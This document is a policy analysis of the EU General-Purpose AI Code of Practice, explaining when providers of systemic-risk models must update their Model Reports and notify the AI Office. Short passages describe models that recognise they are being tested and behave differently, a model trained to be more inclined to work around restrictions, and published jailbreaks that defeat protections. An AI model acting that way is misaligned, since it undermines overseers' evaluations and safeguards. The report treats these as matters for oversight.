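# Updating safety documentation for systemic-risk models under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

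## What the Code requires providers to document, and for whom

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that AI companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Safety and Security chapter, called "the Code" in this report, concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models. A company that signs it (a signatory) commits to writing two kinds of document. It uses a Safety and Security Framework to describe how it assesses and reduces large-scale risks across all its models, and a Safety and Security Model Report to explain why a particular model is safe enough to release. The signatory must send both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, and revise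 them as its models, their uses and the evidence about them change.

### Which models count

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's rule of thumb, given in its *General FAQ*, is that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train and can generate language, images or video.

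Few general-purpose models count as systemic-risk models. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. The Commission must adjust this threshold as technology develops. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

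Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. On that wording, a company that has decided on a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission well before the run passes 10^25. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when it tells the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

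Most of the duties apply to providers that place a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of business. The Commission reads this broadly to include access through a programming interface, and internal use that is essential to a service for third parties or affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house stays outside the Act. The Act's open-source exemptions do not cover systemic-risk models.

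### From Article 55 to a voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024) gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents, such as a death or a major cybersecurity breach, and report them to the AI Office. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

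These duties are broad, and Article 55 doesn't list the documents providers must write. Codes of practice, established under Article 56, fill in the detail. Under the EU AI Act (2024), providers may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. Following the Code gives a company less legal assurance than following a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of conformity with the Act for the requirements the standard covers. By the Code's own terms, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

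Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code's three chapters, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Three working groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the Safety and Security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also hosts the official text.

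### The Framework

A signatory has one Framework for the whole company. It opens with a high-level description of what the company does, and plans to do, to assess and reduce systemic risk. It then sets out the most consequential part, the criteria the company will use to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

The Code prescribes the form of those criteria for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or of people in power. For each, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, it may choose different criteria if tiers are not suitable.

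Suppose a company defines three risk tiers for biological weapons. At tier 1, a model helps a novice no more than a search engine would. At tier 2, it substantially helps trained biologists produce a known pathogen. At tier 3, it helps experts design a new one. If the company's best model is at tier 2, the company has to describe in its Framework the protections each tier requires, justify where it drew the lines between tiers, and estimate when it will have a tier 3 model. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions. Once a model reaches tier 3, no unreached tier remains, so the company has to define a fourth.

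The Framework also covers any influence that outsiders, including governments, have on the decision to release a model, and the process for updating the Framework itself. It has to name who is responsible for each of the four tasks the Code distinguishes: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving independent assurance that the arrangement works. One way to satisfy this is to give the supporting and monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the Code's governance rules that most needs clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it.

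A company must confirm its first Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A Framework is confirmed once it has all the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. If the company notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 5 April, it must confirm the Framework by 22 March, two weeks before release. If it plans to release the model at the end of June, the four-week deadline comes first, and it must confirm the Framework by 29 March.

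The Code also requires a Framework to be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers accept as best practice. Because that forefront moves, a Framework can fall behind if the provider doesn't update it.

### Full assessments, and lighter checks between them

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment in four steps:

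1. It identifies the systemic risks. The four prescribed ones are always on the list. To find others, the company works through risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and it writes scenarios for how each risk it identifies could come about.
2. It analyses each risk. This means gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling the paths to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a verbal grade such as "moderate".
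3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, each one separately and all of them together, by applying the Framework's criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, for later gains in capability, and for protections that someone manages to get around.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds protections and returns to step 1. It may not proceed until the answer at step 3 is yes, which can mean holding the model back or restricting access to it.

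The evaluations in step 2 must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the test setting. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and the Code treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also take part, unless the company has searched in good time and found none qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer", meaning it poses no materially greater risk than a model already accepted as safe.

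Between full assessments, a signatory runs lighter evaluations, often automated, which need not meet the same standards. It runs them at trigger points that it has set in advance and justified in its Framework. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider user access or a new tool for the model. The company from the earlier example might set one at 10^25 FLOP and another at each doubling after that. A training run that ended at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would then pass four trigger points, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times 10^25. If scores on a hacking test jumped at the third, the company would have to consider widening or deepening its assessment, up to a full one.

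Signatories decide how far apart to space their trigger points, because the Code requires only that the points be appropriate. A signatory that spaces them widely could miss a change that closer ones would have caught. Evaluations at trigger points, monitoring of the model after release, and reports of serious incidents can each lead to a new full assessment. A signatory must carry out a new assessment whenever it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety, published or unpublished, no longer holds. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

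### The Model Report

The Model Report records the results. Its main part is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins behind that conclusion. The signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so it records before release some of the facts that would later require it to reassess that conclusion. Finally, it must explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

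The company also describes the model's architecture and training, its versions and uses, and the principles the model is meant to follow, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). It supplies all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each of those evaluations, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. It describes its protections and their limits, attaches any available reports from external evaluators, and outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. Several models can share one Model Report if the risk assessment and mitigation for one cannot be understood without the others.

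The risk justification depends on the Framework throughout. In the biological example, the Model Report might contain evidence that a new model is at tier 2 and that the tier 2 protections work. The company has to explain in the Framework why a tier 2 model with those protections is acceptable. Someone with only the Model Report could check that the model met the company's standard, but not whether the company had good reasons for choosing that standard.

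What each reader receives also differs:

| | Framework | Model Report | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's handling of systemic risk | One model, or several linked ones | Architecture, evaluations, protections and key decisions in more detail |
| AI Office | Full text | Full text, except where national security law requires redactions | On request |
| Public | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summary, on the same condition | No duty to publish |

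The condition on publication gives companies considerable discretion. They may also remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their protections, and they need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. A company's public system card or risk report may share much of its content with the Model Report, but outsiders usually cannot tell how much.

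### Who has signed, and what the others must do

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code of Practice: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to companies with a systemic-risk model, which a signatory need not have. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules.

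Meta announced before the first list of signatories appeared that it would not sign the Code, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either, though that does not mean they publicly refused to sign.

Providers of systemic-risk models who do not sign the Code still have duties under the Act. They must notify the Commission, satisfy Article 55, and argue that their own methods are adequate, which the Commission then assesses. They do not have to write a Framework or a Model Report in the Code's format, or meet the Code's deadlines for revising them. However, they do not get the streamlined compliance that signatories do, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

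Small and medium-sized signatories, and the slightly larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may put less detail into a Model Report where their size requires it, give oversight of risk to a single board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations. The Code still requires them to have a Framework and carry out the full risk assessment.

### When the rules apply

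The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to enforce the obligations, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on schedule. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

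Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. A company that released one systemic-risk model in June 2025 and another that September therefore had to meet the Act's obligations for the second model from the day of release, but has until August 2027 to meet them for the first.

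## What makes a Model Report out of date

A signatory that has released a model must keep its Model Report up to date. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, it has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the risk justification, which is the report's argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds but do not define "material", so each signatory has to judge how much damage to the argument is enough. (A separate rule requires periodic updates for a signatory's most capable models.)

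### A test of the argument rather than the model

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a fairly low bar. A signatory needs only good reason to think that its case for accepting the risks has lost important support. It doesn't have to establish that the risks have become unacceptable. They may still be acceptable for different reasons, which the updated report would then give.

The test is whether the report's risk justification still holds, so the size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether an update is due. Suppose a company moves a model to a new type of chip and rewrites all the software that runs it, but the model's answers, price and protections stay the same. The work could take months without affecting the risk justification. Suppose instead that the company uses a filter to block questions about dangerous pathogens, and exempts one group of business customers after complaints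 about false alarms. An engineer could make that change in a minute, but if the risk justification depended on the filter covering everyone, it would no longer hold.

A Model Report can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. For example, someone might publish a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's protections. This barely affects the argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm, but it may invalidate the argument that protections stop people from misusing a capable model. Many companies will need both arguments, for instance if their model is weak at biology but good at hacking, so one jailbreak can undermine part of a Model Report but not the rest.

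The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, required a material change in the "systemic risk landscape" that undermined the reasons for accepting the risk. The final Code requires only that those reasons be undermined. The difference matters when a company discovers a mistake in its original testing, because the argument for accepting the risk has lost its support even though nothing in the outside world has changed. The third draft also listed improvements in a model's protections as a possible reason to update. The final text omits this example, which makes sense because better protections normally strengthen the argument.

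### The five examples

**A condition named in advance is met.** Measure 7.2, point 2, requires the signatory to list such conditions in the Model Report. For example, a company might write that its argument assumes nobody can remove the model's safety training for less than €50,000. If a university laboratory then publishes a method that costs €300, the company has a ground for updating the report and little room to debate whether the method is important.

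A list of conditions works only if the conditions are precise. A company that writes "a significant change in the threat environment" can argue indefinitely about whether one has happened. The Code sets no minimum number of conditions and no standard of precision, but the AI Office receives the list with the rest of the report and can see how specific it is. A signatory must still respond to an event that isn't on the list, because the general test also applies to events nobody foresaw.

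**The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change.** Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are how it tends to behave, and affordances are what its setup allows, such as the tools and computing power available to it. The Code mentions changes caused by further training after the main training run, access to additional tools, and more computing power at the time of use. For example, a model that could only describe a cyberattack might be able to carry one out once a company gives it a command line. A company might also let a model work on each problem for an hour instead of a minute. Or it might train a model to be more persistent at long tasks and find that the model has also become more inclined to work around restrictions, which is a change in propensity even if its test scores stay the same.

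Planned changes count too, since the example covers capabilities that "will change materially". When a signatory deliberately makes such a change, it has to finish updating the report before releasing the changed model.

**People use the model differently, or build it into different systems.** The signatory must explain in the Model Report how it assumed others would use the model and integrate it into AI systems, so actual use can be compared with those assumptions. If a company assumed that people would mostly use its model to draft text, and a year later software firms are running it in large teams of agents that act without supervision, the assumption has failed even though the model is the same. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Code's lists of risk sources already include adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, which closely fit that kind of use.

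Some in the industry thought this went too far. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the AI Act regulates AI systems separately and that considering the surrounding system should be optional for model providers. The drafters kept changes to a model's integrations as a ground for updating the report. In a recital, they accepted that the chapter covers models, not systems, but said signatories should still consider the systems their models could foreseeably be built into, because these affect how well protections work.

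**A serious incident or near miss involves the signatory's model or a similar one.** Suppose attackers use a rival company's model to write an attack on a water utility. It would be a near miss if the attack failed only because an engineer happened to have taken the target machine offline that morning. A signatory whose model is equally good at hacking and has the same kind of protection would then have some evidence that its protection isn't enough.

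The Code's glossary defines a similar model as one that the signatory can assume, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. This can include a competitor's model. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a narrower definition. It applies the stricter tests for similarly safe or safer models, which would let a company disregard some incidents that the Code's definition covers.

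This example is oddly broad. The equivalent passage on Frameworks covers only incidents and near misses that are likely to indicate unacceptable risk. The Model Report example has no such qualification, so read literally it makes every near miss involving a comparable model a reason to update. The more sensible reading is that a signatory should check its risk justification after any relevant incident or near miss, and update the report if the event undermines that justification, though one could argue that the drafters left the qualification out on purpose. The list gives examples of grounds for believing that something has materially undermined the justification, and a near miss whose cause the signatory has already ruled out for its own model gives no such grounds.

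The position paper on the third draft called for removing near misses from the incident-reporting rules, arguing that they had an "unclear scope" and that the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final Code has no standalone duty to report a near miss to the AI Office, but it still treats one as a possible reason to revise a Model Report.

**The evaluations lose validity, or better methods appear.** An evaluation loses external validity, meaning its results no longer hold outside the test setting, if the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. METR cites two examples from 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes speculated during an evaluation that it was being tested, which made the results harder to interpret. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 could reason about being evaluated, but found no evidence of strategic sabotage. If a company learned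 after release that its model often recognised tests, good behaviour in those tests would become weaker evidence of safety.

Better methods can also undermine an old result. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks by the Code's four prescribed risks and ran them on 18 models, varying the wording of the tests and simulating deployment settings. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted worst-case results instead of averages. A signatory that relied on averages would have reason to re-examine its results, since an attacker needs only one approach that works. This alone may not require an update, because worst-case scoring is a different way of combining results and the company may already have allowed for it in its safety margin.

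This last example also covers anything else that suggests the original assessment was "materially inaccurate". That would include an error, such as a bug that made the model fail tasks it could do.

### What the Code offers instead of a definition

The glossary has entries for "appropriate", "including" and "best practice", but none for "material". Some of the Code's other provisions narrow the possibilities.

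Which changes count depends on the glossary's definition of "model". A model can have many versions, with different training, tools or protections. When a signatory assesses systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, the corresponding versions with few or no protections, and the ones in wide use. So if the most capable version gets a new tool, the signatory can't dismiss the change because no other version has it. But an adjustment to an old version with a few hundred users will rarely matter to the overall argument.

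Under Recital (i), signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This supports judging whether a change is material by its effect on risk, rather than by the number of parameters changed, the cost of the work or the model's version number. The Code's test for similarly safe or safer models also supports this, since it allows signatories to disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

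Recital (c) adds that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A company can reasonably tolerate quite large changes before it revisits the argument in its Model Report if the model is far below any dangerous tier, but even a small change deserves attention if the model is just under a tier for biological weapons.

The signatory's own list of conditions is the most specific guide. A company that listed "a score above 40% on our hacking test" has effectively defined materiality for that risk. METR's template suggests another way to define it. The August 2025 version used the trigger from the Code's third draft, a material change in the risk landscape. The November version adopted the final Code's wording, that the justification is materially undermined, and added "such as if its risk tier changes". A change of tier is easy to recognise and usually important, but it would be a poor definition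 on its own because an argument can fail well before the model reaches the next tier.

Until the AI Office gives its own interpretation, these are the main materials available to signatories. Under Recital (i), signatories must interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act.

### How a signatory finds out

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to conduct post-market monitoring from the day they place a model on the market until they retire it. One stated purpose is to show whether the Model Report needs an update. The duty to update depends on what a signatory has grounds to believe, and the monitoring requirement largely prevents signatories from avoiding that duty by not looking for evidence.

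The Code gives eleven examples of monitoring methods, which signatories must take into account but need not all adopt. They suit different grounds:

- Public leaderboards and outside research can reveal capabilities that the company missed.
- Software repositories, known malware and online forums show how people are using the model.
- Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and records of broken usage rules can show that protections are failing.
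- Private reasoning traces, the working that some models write before answering, may contain signs of a changed propensity or of a model recognising tests. Only the company can check these if it hides them from users.

A company that runs its own products on the model must also monitor the model inside those products. It can't rely on tests of the model alone if, for example, its coding assistant gives the model far more freedom than it had in those tests.

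The signatory must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model on the market, to their reasoning traces if available, and to the corresponding versions with the fewest protections. Evaluators need the less protected versions because a protected model may refuse a dangerous task that it is able to do. Similarly safe or safer models are exempt from these access requirements. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It may therefore know about a problem six weeks before the public does, but as soon as it learns of the problem, it has to consider whether to update the Model Report.

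Monitoring is harder for models that run on other people's computers. A company that lets anyone download its model can't log how they use it, and a company that licenses its model may know little about the products its customers build. If signatories lacked enough information, the third draft required them to use best efforts to get it from licensees and other downstream companies. The final Code addresses that kind of general cooperation in a recital, which recognises its importance but sets out no specific duty. Changed use is therefore probably the easiest of the five grounds to miss.

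### A worked example

A hypothetical company tests its model on a large set of hacking tasks. Its Framework sets the start of a risk tier at 50%, so a model that solves half the tasks needs much stronger protections. The company has also chosen a safety margin of 10 points, so without those protections it accepts only models that score below 40%. The model scores 32%, and the company writes in its Model Report that the risk is acceptable because the score is more than 10 points below the tier.

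The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't prescribe its size. The third draft was somewhat more demanding. Under it, signatories were to use best efforts to make quantitative margins possible, and to use qualitative margins where quantitative ones were not possible.

The company then plans to give the model new tools, which add 5 points in trials. Separately, researchers find a better way to elicit the model's abilities, for example by letting it try several approaches and check its own work. This method adds 15 points to the original score.

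| Situation | Score | Distance from the 50% tier | Distance from the 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 32% | 18 points below | 8 points below |
| New tools only | 37% | 13 points below | 3 points below |
| Better elicitation only | 47% | 3 points below | 7 points above |
| Both, if the gains add up | 52% | 2 points above | 12 points above |

With the new tools alone, the argument in the Model Report still holds, because the model remains more than 10 points below the tier. The company should check that the tools don't create another risk that the hacking test can't measure, and record its reasoning, because the AI Office can ask for the key decisions in its risk assessment. But on these numbers it has no clear ground for an update, although the separate duty to update periodically may still apply.

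A larger test lets the company be more confident in the score. If the test is a random sample of *n* independent tasks and the model solves a proportion *p* of them, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 37% on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 40%. On 100 tasks, the interval would be about 28% to 46%, and the company couldn't be sure that the true figure was under its limit. The company could reasonably use its 10-point margin to cover this error, as long as it doesn't also rely on the same 10 points to cover every other uncertainty.

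Better elicitation, by contrast, makes the report out of date even though nobody has altered the model. The company's stated reason for accepting the risk was that the model scored more than 10 points below the 50% tier. The best available evidence now puts it 3 points below, so that reason no longer holds. The company has to carry out a full risk assessment and update the report, even though the change of tier in METR's example hasn't occurred.

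The company could object that a margin of 3 points might be enough. Part of the original margin was there in case the tests had missed some of what the model could do, and less uncertainty remains now that someone has found and measured the missing ability. This may be right, but it is a new argument, so the company would have to make it in an updated Model Report, where the AI Office could examine it.

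The discovery could also support the opposite conclusion. The Code requires a margin to account for the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and this assessment was 15 points too low. If the company widened its margin to 15 points, the limit would fall to 35%, and the model with new tools, at 37%, would exceed it even without the better elicitation.

If both gains apply in full, the model passes the tier itself and needs the stronger protections described in the Framework. But the combined gain could be larger than the sum of the two, if good elicitation helps the model use its tools better, or smaller, if the tools solve the same tasks that elicitation had already unlocked. The company would have to test the combination.

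Small changes can also add up. Two successive upgrades of 5 points each would take the original model from 32% to 42%, past the limit. If each version were compared only with the previous one, a company could exceed any limit through small upgrades. The test concerns the justification in the Model Report, so it makes sense to compare each new version with the model that the report describes.

### Whether to leave "material" open

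A fixed threshold for materiality would be a poor substitute for judgement. A five-point change on a hacking test means little for a model scoring 10% and a great deal for one scoring 38%, and may mean nothing once the test is too easy. The drafters removed several numerical targets from the evaluation rules in the third draft because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit the number while defeating its purpose. They also thought that counting engineering hours would be inappropriate for many providers, given their size and structure. A materiality threshold would invite the same gaming, with companies choosing tests on which their upgrades made little difference.

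Updating too often also has drawbacks. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another position paper from the German lobby register, objected that six-monthly reporting would divert safety engineers and researchers into writing "redundant documentation". It proposed updating Model Reports after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". The argument is self-interested but has some merit. METR notes in its template that an update under Measure 7.6 generally involves a full risk assessment with external evaluators. If every small improvement required such an assessment, companies would have less time for more important changes and might hesitate to release minor safety fixes.

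Companies' discretion is also limited. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies must define their risk criteria in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance when deciding on a release. For example, a company that has committed to a 10-point margin can't easily call a 15-point discovery immaterial.

However, the company itself chose the margin, drew the tiers and wrote the list of conditions, and it decides whether any condition has been met. CSET notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that before the Code almost none appeared to have defined a threshold. It adds that commercial interests could easily interfere with caution. Those interests are strong here, because judging a change to be material can delay a release by weeks, while judging it immaterial causes no delay. Two companies with identical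 models and evidence could also reach opposite conclusions if one chose a margin of 15 points and the other chose 5.

Outsiders have little chance of catching a bad decision not to update a report. CSET criticises the limited conditions under which companies must publish summaries, and a decision not to update doesn't produce even a summary. *GPAI Code of Practice*, a broadly favourable analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, concludes that the Code's long-term impact will depend partly on how rigorously signatories uphold their commitments. The Code increases that dependence by leaving "material" undefined.

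The wording of the test seems to support flexibility, but the limited outside checking of a signatory's answer seems a good reason to restrict it. The third draft could have satisfied both sides by requiring an updated Model Report to explain, where applicable, why the signatory had concluded that there was no material change and no need for further assessment. The final Code dropped this requirement. A signatory must keep track of its key decisions, but the AI Office sees them only if it asks, and it may not know that there is anything to ask about. A page explaining why a 5-point gain didn't matter would take far less work than a full assessment, and it would give the Office a chance to disagree.

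## Deadlines for updating and for telling the AI Office

Once a signatory has a ground for updating a Model Report, Measure 7.6 of the Code governs how soon it must finish the update, and Measure 7.7 governs how soon the AI Office must have access to it. The time limits start from different events:

| Situation | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company first places a model on the market | No clock; the release date is the deadline | The AI Office has access to the Model Report by release |
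| The company deliberately changes a model and offers the change on the market | No clock; the release date is the deadline | The company finishes the full risk assessment and the updated report before release |
| Any other ground for update arises | The company becomes aware of the ground | "A reasonable amount of time" |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | The last time the company gave the AI Office the report or an update | Six months, with three exceptions |
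| The company confirms an update | Its own final approval | The AI Office has access within five business days |
| The company delays delivery to help a release | The day the AI Office should have had access | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report sent without delay |

Frameworks have a separate timetable, and serious incidents have much shorter reporting deadlines.

### Deliberate changes

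If a deliberate change gives a company grounds to update its Model Report, Samwald and colleagues require the company to finish the update, and the full risk assessment behind it, before offering the change on the market. The company controls the release date, so it can always meet this deadline by delaying the release.

The rule applies only to changes that reach the market. If a company gives a version of the model with new tools only to its own researchers, it has a reasonable amount of time to update the report, unless the Commission treats that kind of internal use as placing the model on the market. The company must still find the risks acceptable before it proceeds, because Measure 4.2 covers a company's own use of a model as well as its release.

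The AI Office may not see an updated Model Report until after customers get the change to the model. For a new model, the company must give the Office access to the report by release. For an updated report, the company must give access within five business days of approving it. A company that approves an updated report on a Thursday and releases the upgraded model the following Monday can therefore wait until the Thursday after the release to send the report.

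### A reasonable amount of time

When an update is needed for any other reason, such as a published jailbreak or a better test, the company "should" finish it "within a reasonable amount of time" of learning about the problem. "Should" is slightly weaker than the "will" used in most of the Code's measures, but a company would struggle to argue that it makes the update optional.

How long an update can reasonably take depends partly on the work involved and the seriousness of the risk. The testing behind an update should normally last at least 20 business days, so a company that needs new tests will probably take more than a month to run them, analyse the results and write them up. A company that only has to correct a mistake in its reasoning could finish in days, because it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still hold. Three months might be defensible for a minor inaccuracy,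 but hardly for a gap in the protections against biological weapons, although the Code sets no upper limit for either.

It is also unclear when the time for updating starts. If an outsider emails a company about a jailbreak, the company will want to reproduce it before accepting that it works. But the duty to update requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the risk justification has failed. The better reading is that the time starts when the company has credible information, and that the reasonable time includes checking it.

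If a company can no longer find a model's risks acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures, such as adding protections, restricting access or withdrawing the model, even while it is still working on the update. The open-ended deadline mostly affects how soon the AI Office can judge whether that response was good enough. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a set of recommendations from a research organisation, identifies this as a weakness in oversight, finding "limited visibility" into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk, before and after deployment.

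### When an update is confirmed

A company must send an update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Under the Code's glossary, an update is confirmed once it has received the approvals required by "the applicable governance procedures", which are the company's own. After discovering a problem, the company has to check it, reassess the risk, write the update, approve it and send it, but only the last step has a fixed time limit.

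If a company requires approval from a board committee that meets every three months, a finished update might wait almost that long without breaking the five-day rule. Whether the wait would break the reasonable-time rule depends on whether an unapproved update counts as "completed", which the Code doesn't settle. Counting it as completed would be odd, because a company could then release an upgrade based on a report that its own management had not accepted. If completion includes approval, the wait for the committee counts towards the reasonable time.

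The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* used "confirmed" for a decision that has its approvals and "awaits only execution of the approved actions". The final definition applies to the document itself, which probably makes the date easier to establish.

The Code doesn't specify who has to approve a Model Report. A company must explain in its Framework how it will determine that an update to that Framework is confirmed, but the Code has no matching requirement for Model Reports. The AI Office may therefore not know in advance whose approval a company needs, or how often that person or committee considers updates.

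The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for managing systemic risk, is the most relevant guidance. Approving Model Reports isn't one of the four responsibilities that a company must allocate, but they suggest a workable arrangement:

- A chief risk officer, who supports and monitors risk management, would run the assessment and prepare the update.
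- The executive who owns the risk, such as the head of research, would approve it jointly with the chief risk officer. The owner also runs the business that benefits from a release, so sole approval would be a poor safeguard.
- The board's risk committee would receive every update, but would have to approve only the most serious ones.

Sending every update to the committee would provide a more independent check, but could add weeks.

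The Commission's report interprets Commitment 8 partly through *effet utile*, the principle that EU rules should be read so that they have practical effect. The same principle would count against a company that used a slow approval procedure to postpone the five-day deadline. To make that argument, the AI Office would need to know when the company finished the update and when the company approved it.

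Companies could avoid the dispute by writing the procedure into their Frameworks. METR's template Framework has sections on Model Report updates and on defining responsibilities, and a company could use either to name the approver and set itself a time limit.

### What the AI Office receives

An update is a revised Model Report that includes any new information from the full risk assessment, so a letter describing the change isn't enough. The report must include a changelog with a version number, the date of the change, and an explanation of how and why the company updated it.

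The changelog doesn't have to show when the company discovered the problem. For example, the AI Office could learn that version 1.2 dates from September and responds to a jailbreak, but not that the company had known about the jailbreak since July. Including the discovery date would make it much easier to judge whether the company took a reasonable amount of time to update.

A company may redact only what a national security law that binds it requires it to redact. The third draft lacked this exception. For example, a company might have tested its model's knowledge of nuclear weapons with its own government, whose secrecy laws prohibit sharing the results abroad. It could redact those results but not its trade secrets, which the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect once the AI Office has them.

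Even an unredacted report may lack some outside evidence, because companies have to include external evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company may also arrange for evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had. The evaluators must then do so when the company supplies its Model Report.

The Code suggests giving the AI Office access through a public link or a sufficiently secure channel that the Office specifies. A public link would put the unredacted report online, so most companies will presumably want the secure channel. Companies must sometimes publish a summary of an update, but the Code sets no deadline for doing so.

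### Sending the report late

Measure 7.7 allows a company to delay delivery of a Model Report by up to 15 business days "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim Model Report without delay.

The interim report contains the risk justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail and an account of how the company decided to proceed. It also describes anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training technique. It needn't include evaluation results, a description of the model's protections or external evaluators' reports. The AI Office can therefore receive the company's argument three weeks before most of the evidence.

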